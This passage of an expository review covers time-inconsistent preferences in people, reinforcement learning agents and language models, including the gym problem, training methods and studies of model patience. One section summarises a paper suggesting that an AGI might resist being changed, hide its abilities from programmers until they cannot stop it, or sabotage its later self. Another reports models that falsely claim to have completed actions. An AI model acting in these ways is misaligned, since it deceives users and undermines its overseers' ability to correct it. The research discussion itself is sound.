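She expects to cut back by 3 hours, because she thinks she gives the added cost a weight of 0.75, but she cuts back by only 2. She explains the shortfall by deciding that parties are even better than she had thought, and her hours creep back up. Her forecast becomes accurate again, so researchers have to compare it with her behavior soon after the change. When the cost next rises, she will again expect to cut back more than she does. A patient agent with noisy foresight would also make errors, but they should average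 out over many changes if it has an accurate idea of what events are usually like.

The $100 offer to payday borrowers was a test of this kind. Experienced borrowers, who had predicted their ordinary borrowing correctly, overestimated how much the offer would reduce it. Heidhues and colleagues take this as evidence for their model, since borrowers who had learned their β should have predicted the effect.

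Gym members in the commitment experiment seem to have done better. They overestimated their visits by about four a month both with and without a payment of $7 a visit, so they predicted the payment's effect almost exactly. But that effect depends on how many visits are close to being worth making, and this number may differ between members' expected and actual attendance. Comparing predicted and actual effects is reliable only for people whose forecasts were right before the terms changed, which was true of the experienced borrowers but not of the gym members.

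## A reinforcement learning agent in the gym problem: naive, sophisticated or resolute

Hu and Zhou's procedure for turning a naive agent into a sophisticated one is an algorithm, so a computer could run it on an artificial agent. Computer scientists usually train such agents by reinforcement learning. The agent starts in some state and picks an action, and the environment returns a number called the reward and a new state. One run from start to finish is called an episode. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward. Later rewards usually count for less because of a discount factor γ, which plays the same role as δ in economics.

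Most reinforcement learning uses exponential discounting, so the agent keeps its plans. With any other discounting, the agent may be naive, sophisticated or resolute, depending on how the designer trains it.

### The gym problem

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) uses a small example to show the difference between naive, sophisticated and resolute agents. An agent starts outside a gym. It can go home, which ends the episode, or buy a membership, which has a reward of −1. As a member, it can go home or exercise, and exercising has a reward of −16. If it exercises, it enjoys the benefits one step later, for a reward of 30. A reward t steps ahead has weight 1/(1 + t), so the first three weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

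At the start, buying a membership and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home. Once the agent is a member, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. The preference reverses because the weight on the effort doubles, from 1/2 to 1, while the weight on the benefit rises only from 1/3 to 1/2.

| Agent | At the start | As a member | Value from the start | Total reward, undiscounted |
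|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Buys | Exercises | 1 | 13 |
| Naive | Buys | Goes home | −1 | −1 |
| Sophisticated | Goes home | Would go home | 0 | 0 |

A gym could charge the naive agent any fee below 2 for a membership that the agent will never use. The sophisticated agent would pay as much, but only for a membership that took away the option of going home.

Now suppose that the designer wants the agent to exercise and can add a bonus. A resolute agent needs none. For the other two, a bonus just over 1 is enough if it arrives at the exercise step, because it tips the member's choice between −1 and 0. If the bonus arrives one step later, along with the benefits, the member counts it at half, so it has to be just over 2. Every further step of delay adds 1 to the bonus required. (An agent with β = 1/2 and δ = 1 would need just over 2 however long the delay.)

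The bonus for exercising has to be the same for both types, since they have the same preferences once they are members. It also gets the sophisticated agent to join, because the agent now foresees that it will exercise. A bonus of just over 1 for buying the membership persuades the sophisticated agent to join, but the agent then doesn't exercise.

### Definitions for any environment

Skalse and Abate define the three types for any discount function d, where d(t) is the weight on a reward t steps ahead. Let V_n be the expected reward from now on, with weight d(n + t) on the reward t steps ahead. V_0 then reflects the agent's current preferences, and V_n the preferences it had n steps ago. After any history of n steps:

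- A resolute agent follows the policy with the highest V_n.
- A naive agent finds a policy with the highest V_0 and takes its first action. It does the same again at the next step.
- A sophisticated agent takes the action with the highest V_0, given what it will actually do at every later step.

For the member, n is 1. The resolute agent values exercising at −16/2 + 30/3 = 2, and the naive and sophisticated agents value it at −1.

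With exponential discounting, moving from V_0 to V_n only multiplies the value of every policy by γⁿ, and Skalse and Abate prove that all three types then coincide with the ordinary optimal policy. Strotz showed that any other discount function that depends only on delay reverses some choice in some environment, though not necessarily in every one. For example, if the benefits of exercise were worth 40, a member would value exercising at −16 + 20 = 4, and all three agents would buy and exercise.

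A policy of each type exists whenever every episode must end within a certain number of steps. But a resolute agent may have to keep track of time. Suppose some episodes begin with the agent already a member. In those episodes it goes home, because it values exercising at −1 from the start. In episodes where it first buys a membership, it then exercises. The agent is in the same state in both cases, so its policy can't depend on the current state alone.

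If there is no final step, a sophisticated agent may have to randomise. Suppose a task takes 6 units of effort and brings a benefit of 20 in the next period, with β = 1/2 and δ = 0.9, and the agent can do it on any day. Doing it today is worth −6 + 9 = 3. If the agent would certainly do it tomorrow, waiting is worth 0.45 × 12 = 5.4, so it waits. If it would never do it later, waiting is worth nothing, so it does the task today. An agent whose rule can't depend on the date therefore can't follow a rule of always doing the task or never doing it. It can follow a rule of doing the task with probability 1/9 each day, because waiting is then also worth 3. Bayraktar, Huang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* that randomised policies of this kind exist for general discount functions, under some technical conditions.

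The type also matters to anyone inferring an agent's goals from its behavior, the main subject of Skalse and Abate's paper. An observer who assumes exponential discounting and sees the naive agent buy a membership and go home has to conclude that the agent likes buying memberships. Skalse and Abate show that even if the observer knows the right type and discount function, unlimited observation generally leaves the rewards too uncertain to tell what an agent with the same goals and a different discount function should do.

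### Short-sighted agents that keep their plans

An agent that goes home from the gym may care very little about the future without ever changing its mind. The table shows how several agents value exercising in the gym problem, excluding the membership fee.

| How the agent weighs rewards | Exercising, seen from the start | Exercising, seen as a member |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | +14 | +14 |
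| Exponential, γ = 1/2 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Counts everything up to the exercise step, nothing after | −16 | −16 |
| Looks one step ahead from wherever it is | −16 | +14 |
| Hyperbolic, 1/(1 + t) | +2 | −1 |

The agent with γ = 1/2 never joins, and it wouldn't exercise if someone gave it a membership. An agent with γ = 0, such as one trained only on a supervisor's immediate approval of each action, counts only the current reward, so it has no preferences about later steps that it could reverse. Neither agent needs a commitment device, and teaching either one to predict its own behavior wouldn't change what it does.

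The third agent in the table has a fixed horizon, giving full weight to every reward up to a set date and none to later ones. As the date approaches, fewer steps remain, but the relative weights of any two dates stay the same. *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (Lesmana and Pun, 2021) uses the sum of rewards up to a fixed final date as the standard example of a consistent objective. This objective isn't an exception to Strotz's result, because its weights depend on the date and not on the delay. In *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011), Lattimore and Hutter extended the result to agents whose discounting changes with age and worked out which of these are consistent. They also found that an agent whose discounting is nearly consistent will have little to regret about its later changes of plan.

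An agent with a rolling horizon looks a set number of steps ahead from its current step, like a chess program that searches six moves deep and searches again after each move. Skalse and Abate call this bounded planning, and it is time-inconsistent. Suppose the agent looks two steps ahead and can have a reward of either 1 at time 1 or 5 at time 3. At time 0 it prefers the 1 because the 5 is beyond its horizon, but at time 1 the 5 is within its horizon and it prefers to wait.

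The reversal is the opposite of present bias, since the agent plans to take the small reward and then holds out for the large one. Foresight can therefore leave the agent with less reward. A sophisticated agent knows at time 0 that it will wait for a reward it does not yet value. It would give up 0.5 to commit to the reward of 1 and end up with 0.5, while a naive agent would get 5.

The gym problem reverses in the same way. With a horizon of one step, a sophisticated agent refuses even a free membership, because it foresees that it would exercise, but the benefits lie beyond its horizon. A naive agent doesn't mind accepting, since it plans to go home. It then exercises and collects a total of 14.

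### Which training method produces which type

An agent's type depends on whether it counts delay from the start of the episode or from the current step, and on what later behavior is assumed in its training.

| Method | Counts delay from | Later behavior taken as given | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring whole episodes | The start | The rest of the same episode | Resolute |
| Replanning at each step | The current step | Whatever looks best now | Naive |
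| Learning from its own later behavior | The current step | What the agent really does | Sophisticated |

#### Scoring whole episodes

The designer can score each complete episode from its first step, without using the member's own preferences, and adjust the policy towards episodes with higher scores. The three possible episodes in the gym problem score 1, −1 and 0, so the agent learns to buy and exercise.

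A small change to this method produces a different type of agent. Designers often credit each action only with the rewards that follow it, since it can't have caused earlier ones. If they also restart the discounting at each action, exercising gets a credit of −1, and the agent learns not to exercise. Buying is worthwhile only while the agent still exercises on more than half of its visits, so it then learns not to buy, which makes it sophisticated. With exponential discounting, restarting the discounting would not have mattered.

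#### Replanning at each step

An agent with a model of its environment can compute the best plan from its current state, take the first step and then compute again. In the gym problem, it buys the membership and then goes home. Lesmana and Pun mention policies built this way, which other researchers call dynamically optimal, but set them aside because they generally lack theoretical guarantees. If the agent plans only a limited number of steps ahead, each new calculation also moves the horizon forward. Replanning towards a fixed date without discounting does no harm.

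#### Learning from its own later behavior

Many algorithms use bootstrapping, which means they estimate the value of a state from the estimated value of the next state. If the estimate for the next state reflects what the agent actually does there, the agent takes its own lapses into account, as a sophisticated agent would.

The usual version stores only one number for each plan in each state, which is not enough here. When the time comes, a member values exercising at −1, but at the start the same plan is worth 2 before the fee, and multiplying −1 by a discount factor cannot give 2. Lesmana and Pun's backward policy iteration therefore also records what later rewards are worth under the preferences at each earlier step. It starts at the last decision and works back, like the worker with the four Saturdays. They prove that, under their assumptions, it arrives at a sophisticated policy.

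They also had to redefine what counts as an improvement. Standard methods rely on a better choice at one step never lowering the policy's value at another. This fails in the gym problem, where a member who switches from exercising to going home gains 1 by its own preferences, but the value from the start falls from 1 to −1.

This kind of inconsistency can also have causes other than discounting. Lesmana and Pun test their method on an investor whose objective is inconsistent because it rewards a high final return but penalizes variance. They warn that any change to a consistent objective may make it inconsistent, including changes designers make to help an agent learn.

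Lesmana and Pun argue that sophisticated policies are often preferable to resolute ones, even though resolute ones score higher when judged from the start. A plan made at the start may not suit what happens later, especially over a long period. A resolute policy reduces this problem by specifying an action for every foreseeable event, so the argument is strongest when something happens that the agent's model left out, or when people want the agent to reconsider. They also point out that general methods for finding resolute policies quickly become impractical.

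#### Two systems in one agent

In *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, Peysakhovich (2019) builds an agent from an impulsive system and a deliberate one. The agent eats a donut today but commits itself to kale tomorrow. The two systems can discount differently. If one counts only the current reward, the other doesn't discount at all, and the agent weights the two equally, the current reward gets twice the weight of each later reward. This is the β-δ formula with β = 1/2 and δ = 1.

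In what Peysakhovich calls the sophisticated version, the agent chooses the action with the highest combined value, and both systems update their estimates on the assumption that it will take that action. The gym problem suggests that this need not converge to the policy that is best for the two systems combined, contrary to his claim. With the two systems just described, a member values exercising at −16 + 14 = −2 and goes home, so the agent never joins and gets 0. At the start, joining and exercising has a combined value of 13 − 1 = 12. The method finds the sophisticated policy, not the one the two systems together would have chosen in advance.

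### Agents that discount hyperbolically

Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, designed and trained agents to discount hyperbolically, and justified this by the risk of dying before a reward arrives. An agent that faces a known, constant probability of death at each step should discount exponentially, because a later reward counts only in proportion to the agent's chance of surviving to collect it. If the agent doesn't know how dangerous the environment is, its estimated chance of surviving t steps can be 1/(1 + t), which is a hyperbolic discount.

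But an agent that has survived has learned that the environment is probably safer than it feared. Its chance of surviving the first step is 1/2, and once it has, its chance of surviving the next is (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3. A gym member who reasons this way values exercising at −16 + 20 = 4 and exercises. The agent that goes home is discounting as if it had just started and had no evidence about the danger. Uncertain risk therefore justifies the hyperbolic curve at the start but not a later change of mind.

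Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, use the survival chances in this way. Their method works for general discount functions and produces a policy that depends on how much time has passed. The policy is in effect resolute, because dividing all the weights by the chance of having survived so far doesn't change which plan is best. With the curve 1/(1 + t), the agent becomes more patient over time, because the chance of surviving one more step rises from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on.

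Fedus and colleagues' agent is harder to classify. It relies on the fact that 1/(1 + t) is the average of γᵗ over all discount factors γ between 0 and 1. The agent learns a separate estimate of an action's value for each of many discount factors, and a weighted average of these estimates approximates the hyperbolic value. This works when all the estimates assume the same later behavior, and the agent is sophisticated if it then behaves that way.

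They build on Q-learning, the standard method, which normally computes each estimate as if the agent will later do whatever is best under that estimate's discount factor. In the gym problem, the estimates for high γ then include the value of exercising, while those for low γ include the value of going home. Averaged over all γ, buying seems to be worth 1.76, more than the 1 that a naive agent expects from it. But the average value of exercising as a member is still −1, so the agent buys and goes home. An agent trained this way is at least as optimistic as a naive one in any environment, because each estimate is computed using the later actions that maximize it. Lesmana and Pun note that nobody has established in what sense, if any, the policies learned by such methods are optimal.

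The experiments can't show whether the agent is naive, sophisticated or resolute. In the first, the agent chooses once between paths of different lengths and has no later decisions, so all three types would behave alike. The hyperbolic estimates matched the true values of the paths much better than any single discount factor did, with an average squared error of 0.002 against 0.566 or more. In the second, the hyperbolic agent beat a strong standard agent in 14 of 19 randomly selected Atari video games. But an agent that learned over many horizons and acted on exponential values did about as well, so learning over many horizons seems to have helped, and acting hyperbolically made no significant difference.

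Bayraktar and colleagues criticise both groups for computing policies that an agent would not carry out. Schultheis and colleagues make almost the opposite criticism of the earlier method, that its fixed policy can't capture preference reversals. A resolute policy is sustainable if the designer freezes it after training, because the agent then keeps carrying it out. Bayraktar and colleagues' criticism applies if the agent instead keeps learning or replanning, with its discounting restarted at every step.

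### Commitment without foresight

A learning agent can commit itself in advance even if it has no explicit forecast of its later choices. Suppose it will choose between $100 at once and $150 a day later, and that six days before the choice it can enter a state in which only the $150 will be available. If it weights a reward t days away by 1/(1 + t), it would take the $100 at the time of choice, since the $150 is then worth only 75. Six days earlier, the $100 is worth 14.3 and the $150 is worth 18.8, so it enters the state that removes the $100.

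In *Don't Let Me Do That!*, Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012) tested four reinforcement learning models on problems of this form, and only one could commit itself. The others could discount hyperbolically only in special cases, such as over a single step. A model that stores one number per state can't commit itself because it records 100 for the choice and 75 for the alternative. It then discounts both over the same six days, so the choice always has the higher value.

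Their own model succeeded. It consists of many small learners, each with its own exponential discount factor and its own estimates, and together they discount approximately hyperbolically. Each learner updates its estimates from what actually happens after every step. If the agent keeps taking the $100, all the learners, even the patient ones, come to value having the choice as $100. The patient ones value the alternative more, and six days ahead they outweigh the rest, so the agent commits. If each learner had instead based its estimates on the later option it valued most, as in Q-learning, none would have valued keeping both options less than committing, and the agent would never have committed.

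Commitment is therefore weaker evidence of self-knowledge than economists have often assumed, at least for agents that have faced the same choice many times. Kurth-Nelson and Redish think commitment could arise in animals and people from reinforcement alone, without awareness of a later reversal. They also describe a version in which a deliberate system predicts what an impulsive one will do. How much human commitment depends on such awareness was unknown when they wrote.

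They also found that the most impulsive agents have the strongest preference for commitment, provided there is enough time between the commitment and the choice. Commitment here is free and always works, unlike the contracts that people with a severe bias should refuse, which involved a stake that might be lost on a hard day. The result is also sensitive to the exact discount curve. Kurth-Nelson and Redish predicted that, of two people whose choices both fitted a curve close to 1/(1 + t), one would commit and the other would avoid commitment when offered the same sums and delays.

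### An agent that could rewrite itself

A sufficiently capable program might choose its own discount function, which people can't do. In *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) ask what this would mean for an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with abilities at least as broad as a person's. They argue that theorists have wrongly assumed that a rational AGI would stick to its plans. Economists call an agent rational if its preferences are complete and transitive and it acts on them, and that definition doesn't require exponential discounting.

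In their example, an agent that weights a reward t days away by 1/(1 + t) will choose on Tuesday between a reward of 16 that day and one of 30 on Wednesday. On Monday it values them at 8 and 10 and prefers to wait for the 30, but by Tuesday the values are 16 and 15, so it prefers the 16. The numbers are the same as in the gym problem, with a reward in place of the effort.

An agent that foresees this on Monday could change its weights to 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the number of periods since the change. On Tuesday m is 1, so the two rewards are still worth 8 and 10, and the agent waits for the 30. A sophisticated agent that makes this change becomes resolute.

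Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why an AGI might leave its preferences alone, at least at first:

- Its designers may have blocked such changes.
- It may not want to be changed, even to reach its other goals.
- It may have other ways to control its later self.
- It may hide the ability from its programmers until they can no longer stop it.
- Even a tiny delay may cost it resources that it can never recover.
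- It may lack a reliable clock, since by Einstein's theory time passes at a different rate for a fast-moving agent or one near a black hole.

The third reason leads to their strangest suggestion, that an AGI might deliberately make its later self less intelligent or corrupt the information that reaches it. The later self would know that its predecessor had been better at making decisions and had wanted nearly the same things, so it might defer to the earlier plan. This works only if the earlier self can plan in advance for most situations, and the weakened agent may make bad mistakes in the rest.

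This all assumes that the AGI is sophisticated. A naive one would expect to wait for the 30 anyway and would see nothing to repair. Miller and Yampolskiy describe both types of person, but they don't consider a naive AGI. They also claim that an AGI whose preferences emerged unpredictably would almost certainly be time-inconsistent, because most discount functions are. That would follow only if training were equally likely to produce any discount function. But standard methods use exponential discounting, and an agent trained on whole episodes can be resolute under any discount function without rewriting itself.

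Self-modification would also affect how far ahead the agent looks. With the weights 1/(1 + t + m), the next step counts for half as much as the current one when m is 0, but for 100/101 as much when m is 99, so an impatient agent would make itself steadily more patient. An agent with a rolling horizon of two steps gives no weight at time 0 to anything after time 2. If it fixed those preferences, from time 3 onwards it would care about nothing.

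Miller and Yampolskiy urge programmers who can choose an AGI's preferences to make them time-consistent, because this would simplify aligning the AGI with human needs. Time-consistent preferences would remove the agent's motive to sabotage or bind its later self. They would not determine how far ahead the agent should look, since an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0, one with γ = 0.999 and one that ignores everything after a fixed date all keep their plans.

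## Language models choosing between sooner and later

Language models learn mostly by predicting text that people wrote, and their developers then train them further to follow instructions. Developers don't give them a discount function for delayed payments, so researchers have tried to infer one by asking them the questions that economists ask people.

### Patience that depends on the question

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a questionnaire with 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. Its scoring assumes that a sum t days away is worth 1/(1 + kt) of its face value, so a higher k means more impatience. The human figures come from an earlier study of heroin users and a control group.

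| Who answered | k | Days until a sum loses half its value |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, a Claude model and a Gemini model | 0.0016 | 625 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 400 |
| Qwen3-4B, told to answer as a heroin user | 0.0041 | 244 |
| Human controls | 0.013 | 77 |
| Heroin users | 0.025 | 40 |

The paper reports discount rates for language models that are three to eight times lower than those of human controls. The threefold gap comes from the small model playing a heroin user. Without that role, the rates are five to eight times lower.

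A closer test found less patience. For each question, Rios-Sialer and colleagues varied the later sum, up to 20 times the sum on offer today, to find the point at which the answer flipped. Qwen3-4B flipped on 26 of the 27 questions, and its median k at those points was 0.018, making it less patient than the human controls. Some flips made no economic sense. In one run, the model took $47 today over $924 in 160 days, but chose to wait when the later sum was $925. It gave nearly the same explanation both times, in favor of taking the $47.

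Asking for written reasoning before the answer affected the two sizes of Qwen3 differently. The 4B model then flipped on only 10 questions, because it usually chose the money today whatever the later sum was. It turned down $620 in a week for $31 today, reasoning that the $31 was available immediately. The 8B model flipped on 12 questions instead of 8, with almost no change in its average k. The "paradoxical patience" that the paper reports for this model appeared when it played a heroin user. It chose to wait on 22 of the 27 original questions, often writing about recovery, and once chose to wait 117 days for $54 it could have had immediately. These are two models from one family, so the comparison doesn't show that larger models generally become more patient when they reason.

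### Why dated sums are not enough

Suppose a model takes $100 today over $150 in a month. An exponential discounter with a monthly δ of 0.6 would do the same, and so would a present-biased agent with β = 0.6 and δ = 1, since both value the $150 at $90. Researchers could tell the two apart by delaying both payments by a year. The exponential discounter would still take the $100, while the present-biased agent would prefer the $150 but reverse that choice once the $100 was available immediately.

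Some studies don't include a choice with a payment today. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) asked 12 models to choose between 20 cents in four weeks and an amount in one week that fell in steps from 20 cents to 13. Both payments are in the future, so β multiplies both and cancels out. The answers can therefore provide evidence about δ, but not about present bias.

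Mazyaki and colleagues mainly tested whether instructions could change the models' patience. They calculated a discount factor from the point at which each model switched to waiting, once when it was told to be future-oriented and once when it was told to be present-oriented. The largest possible difference between the two was 0.33. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini came close to it, and some models, including GPT-4o, were less patient when told to be future-oriented. A fitted discount factor also means little for models that give scattered answers to the same question, as Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o did, or the same answer every time, as grok-3 and a Gemma model did.

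*Artificial Finance* (2025) uses a method that can separate β from δ. It finds the amount X in one period and the amount Y in ten periods that an agent values as much as 100 today. Then δ = (X/Y)^(1/9) and β = 100/(δX). If a model's answers were 132 and 209, its δ would be 0.95 and its β 0.8.

Even this shows only how a model ranks options at one moment. Concluding that the model would reverse its choice requires assuming that it will weigh delays the same way when it chooses again later. An agent whose weights depend on the calendar date could give the same two answers and keep its plans. β and δ are hard to estimate separately even when researchers can follow real decisions over time. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) finds that such data can give a precise estimate of the product βδ but probably not of either parameter alone.

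Using money as the reward is also a problem. O'Donoghue and Rabin pointed out that people can borrow and save, so their choices between sooner and later payments may not reveal present bias. The problem is worse for a model, which never receives the $100. None of these questions covers what the model expects to choose later, so none measures β-hat.

### A deadline only one payment can meet

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models take account of a stated deadline. They gave 30 models 960 prompts each, offering $20,000 in six months or a sum between $100,000 and $500,000 in ten years. Most prompts gave a date by which the money had to matter. If that date is one, two or five years away, only the $20,000 arrives in time, so a coherent agent has to choose it.

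Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 most closely. It chose the payment that would come too late 47 to 53 percent of the time. When they swapped the order of the two options, it chose the same payment in at most 6 percent of cases, because it mostly picked whichever was listed first. The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3 chose correctly 95 to 100 percent of the time.

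Rios-Sialer and colleagues think the Claude models used a simple rule, choosing the early payment for any deadline under ten years. That pattern alone is weak evidence, since a model that reasoned correctly would also switch at ten years, when the larger payment arrives. Their better evidence is that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 began to choose based on the order of the options when the deadline was 20 or 50 years away.

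Without a deadline, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose the ten-year payment 96 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 chose it 94 percent of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose it 62 percent of the time on average, but 100 percent when it was presented second and 23 percent when it was presented first.

Both payments are in the future, so β does not affect the choice between them either. The test shows whether a model can work with a fixed horizon that someone else sets, but an agent that passes can still abandon its plan next month.

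### Changing the preference from inside

Rios-Sialer and colleagues then looked for the preference inside Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Several methods pointed to the middle and later layers, roughly 17 to 35. Using layer 26, a simple classifier could identify with 99 percent accuracy whether a text took a short-term or a long-term view.

The researchers tried to change the preference by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations as it ran, a technique called steering. Steering at layer 22 multiplied the odds of a long-term answer relative to a short-term one by about 3.4. Steering in the opposite direction produced more short-term answers. Stronger steering lowered the quality of the text. The researchers call their evidence suggestive.

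*Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) tests whether such a vector, derived from short-term and long-term answers to other questions, also changes a model's advice about money. The prompts offer one sum now or a larger one later, in 768 combinations of ratio, delay and size for each setting. Because one payment is immediate and the delays vary, this design could in principle reveal a β as well as a δ.

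Steering would also let researchers create a naive agent. They could ask a model what it will choose, then steer it towards the short term before it chooses. Its forecast would come from preferences it no longer had when it chose.

### Choices that unfold over time

In the marshmallow experiment, a child could eat one treat now or get two by waiting. Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026), in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, adapted it for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. At each minute of a simulation lasting about 20 minutes, an agent could eat for a reward of 1 or keep waiting for a reward of 2 at the end. Over 19,200 runs, 12.5 percent of agents ate at the first step, 11.6 percent ate later, and 75.9 percent waited to the end.

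The agents that ate at once may have been present-biased, or they may have been impatient but consistent. Discounting alone does not explain the agents that waited and then gave in. If an agent prefers to wait when the second marshmallow is 20 minutes away, waiting should look even better at ten minutes, because the larger reward is closer and eating still brings only one marshmallow. This is true for every discount function that gives nearer rewards more weight, whether the agent is naive, sophisticated or time-consistent. These agents may have given in by chance or because of their peers' example, since agents that could see what their peers did had somewhat higher odds of eating.

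The roles that Manakina and colleagues assigned had much larger effects. In any given minute, the odds of eating were 66 times as high for agents told they were children as for agents told they were adults. Without instructions about age or craving, nearly every agent waited. Making agents question themselves before each choice was supposed to help them wait, but it raised the odds of eating by 42 percent.

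This benchmark improves on questionnaires by recording what agents do. But Manakina and colleagues did not ask the agents beforehand what they planned or expected to do, so readers can't compare the agents' actions with those plans or expectations.

An agent may also seem impatient because it makes mistakes. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B play three games about cooperation. Each game lasted one to five rounds, and the model knew the rule its scripted partner followed. In each round the model chose a number from 0 to 10, such as how many tokens to put into a shared fund. A low contribution might mean that the model discounts later rounds, plans only one round ahead, or cares little about its partner.

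To separate these explanations, Abels and colleagues fitted a model with a discount factor and four kinds of imperfection: imprecise choices, sometimes planning only one round ahead, repeating the last action, and random lapses. With 500 scenarios per game, this model predicted unseen choices better than one that assumed perfect planning.

Their model has no β, so it can't represent present bias directly. The agent shows a similar pull towards immediate rewards only on decisions where it plans just one round ahead. The fitted agent is also naive by construction. When it plans further ahead, it assumes that it will make the best choice in every later round, even though in the model it sometimes lapses or looks only one round ahead. The fit can therefore show that a language model makes errors, but not whether it foresees them.

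Abels and colleagues also gave the three models 15 choice tests of the kind economists use on people. There the models valued their partner's payoff about as much as their own, but in the games they gave it almost no weight. The difference persisted in the last round, when there were no future payoffs left to discount. The tests concerned generosity and the environment, not patience, but the results are a reason to doubt that a discount rate from a questionnaire will predict what a model does when it has to give something up to wait.

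### Plan, forecast and act

To tell whether a model is naive or sophisticated, researchers need to observe what it prefers in advance, what it predicts it will do, and what it does when the time comes, as Carrera and colleagues did with gym members.

Suppose a task brings a benefit of 20 one step after the work, with δ = 1, and researchers vary the cost of the work. In advance, a model chooses to do the task at any cost up to 20. It predicts that it will do it at any cost up to 18, but does it only at costs up to 12. Its β is then 12/20, or 0.6, and its β-hat is 18/20, or 0.9. If researchers use only one cost, they can still distinguish several patterns:

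| Prefers in advance | Forecasts | Does | What the pattern fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | Work | No reversal at this cost |
| Work | Work | Skip | Naive |
| Work | Skip | Skip | Sophisticated |
| Skip | Skip | Skip | Short-sighted or unwilling, but consistent |
| Skip | Skip | Work | Naive, with a rolling horizon |

Experiments on language models need extra precautions. If the forecast is still in the conversation when the model chooses, the model may simply stick to what it wrote, so researchers should also test it with the forecast and the choice in separate conversations. They have to vary the order of the options, because order strongly affects some models. They also need to allow for noise. A model with no present bias that prefers to work but answers wrongly 10 percent of the time would choose work in advance and then skip it in 9 percent of trials. It would make the opposite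 switch equally often, whereas present bias makes switches away from work more common than switches toward it.

Delays are also hard to test, because a model doesn't experience a week between two messages. Manakina and colleagues told their agents that another minute had passed. A long task with a limited number of steps might be a better test, because the agent would actually use up steps at a particular point in its work. A model that correctly forecasts its own choices may also only appear sophisticated, so researchers would have to change the incentives and ask it again.

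### Promises that nothing can keep

Some of the closest evidence about models' forecasts concerns promises. A chatbot that offers to remind a user tomorrow usually won't run again until the user writes. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, call this kind of offer an empty commitment, a promise that the agent's tools and software can't carry out.

Tang and colleagues wrote or collected 293 requests, such as a reminder to pay the rent, and gave them to models in five setups. One had no tools, one had basic tools such as a clock, and the others added a scheduler, a memory or a way to pass requests to human staff. With no tools and no information about the setup, four open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters failed in 45.9 percent of replies. They made an empty promise in 37.2 percent and falsely claimed to have already done something in 8.7 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol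 failed in 4.4 percent. In 81.6 percent of its replies, it declined the request or told the user how to get the same result without it. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the replies, including its own. After checking its judgments of the open models against human labels, Tang and colleagues concluded that the true failure rate for those models was at least 31.5 percent.

They tried three remedies:

- Telling the model the facts, for example that it runs only when the user writes, lowered the failure rate without tools from 45.9 to 25 percent. It made no difference when the model had a scheduler.
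- Instructing it never to promise what it had not scheduled cut failures without tools by 40.6 percentage points. With a scheduler, however, the models refused more requests that they could have met, by 8.8 points.
- Checking each reply and having the model rewrite the bad ones cut failures without tools by 42.5 points, and with a scheduler it raised needless refusals by only 0.8 points.

A chatbot's empty promise resembles a naive agent's plan because both rest on an overly optimistic forecast of later behaviour, but present bias does not cause the chatbot's error. A naive person is able to go to the gym later but prefers not to when the time comes, whereas the chatbot has no later self that could act. A few facts about its software are enough to correct many of its promises.

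A model with a scheduler can make sure today that something happens tomorrow. In 7.6 percent of cases, excluding replies that mainly asked the user for details, the open models promised a later action without making the necessary tool call. A naive agent might do this because it sees no need to arrange anything in advance, but a model that is careless with its tools might do it too. Using the scheduler isn't evidence of sophistication either, because it is free and doesn't restrict what the model can choose.

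Tang and colleagues mention other studies that compare an earlier statement with a later act. PM-Bench and TriggerBench, both from 2026, test whether agents remember to act on an intention when the moment arrives. Other studies from the same year found that agents broke procedures they had agreed to follow, or that models broke public promises when they benefited from doing so. The promised act was possible in these studies, so they are better candidates for showing a reversal. But forgetting can explain a missed intention, and an agent that gains from a promise may make it without expecting to keep it. Measuring β-hat requires a forecast that the model gains nothing from making, such as its estimate of the chance that another copy of itself will finish a task under the same conditions.

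### Copied impatience

A model may choose the smaller sum because people in its training text often do, or because they often explain why one should. Several results fit this explanation. Qwen3-4B gave immediate access and immediate needs as its reasons for taking $31 today, whether the later sum was $85 or $620. Qwen3-8B, when playing a heroin user, repeated the language of recovery and became patient, although the real heroin users had been more impatient than the controls. In the study by Mazyaki and colleagues, one model explained its choice as typical discounting behaviour. When the researchers asked how it knew, its reply was that it had no personal preferences, no inherent sense of time and no use for money.

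Models may also have copied their patience from their training text. Advice about money usually recommends waiting for a large enough return, and the marshmallow experiment is so well known that many texts treat waiting as the right answer. So even if agents without an assigned role almost always wait, that doesn't show that they value the later reward more.

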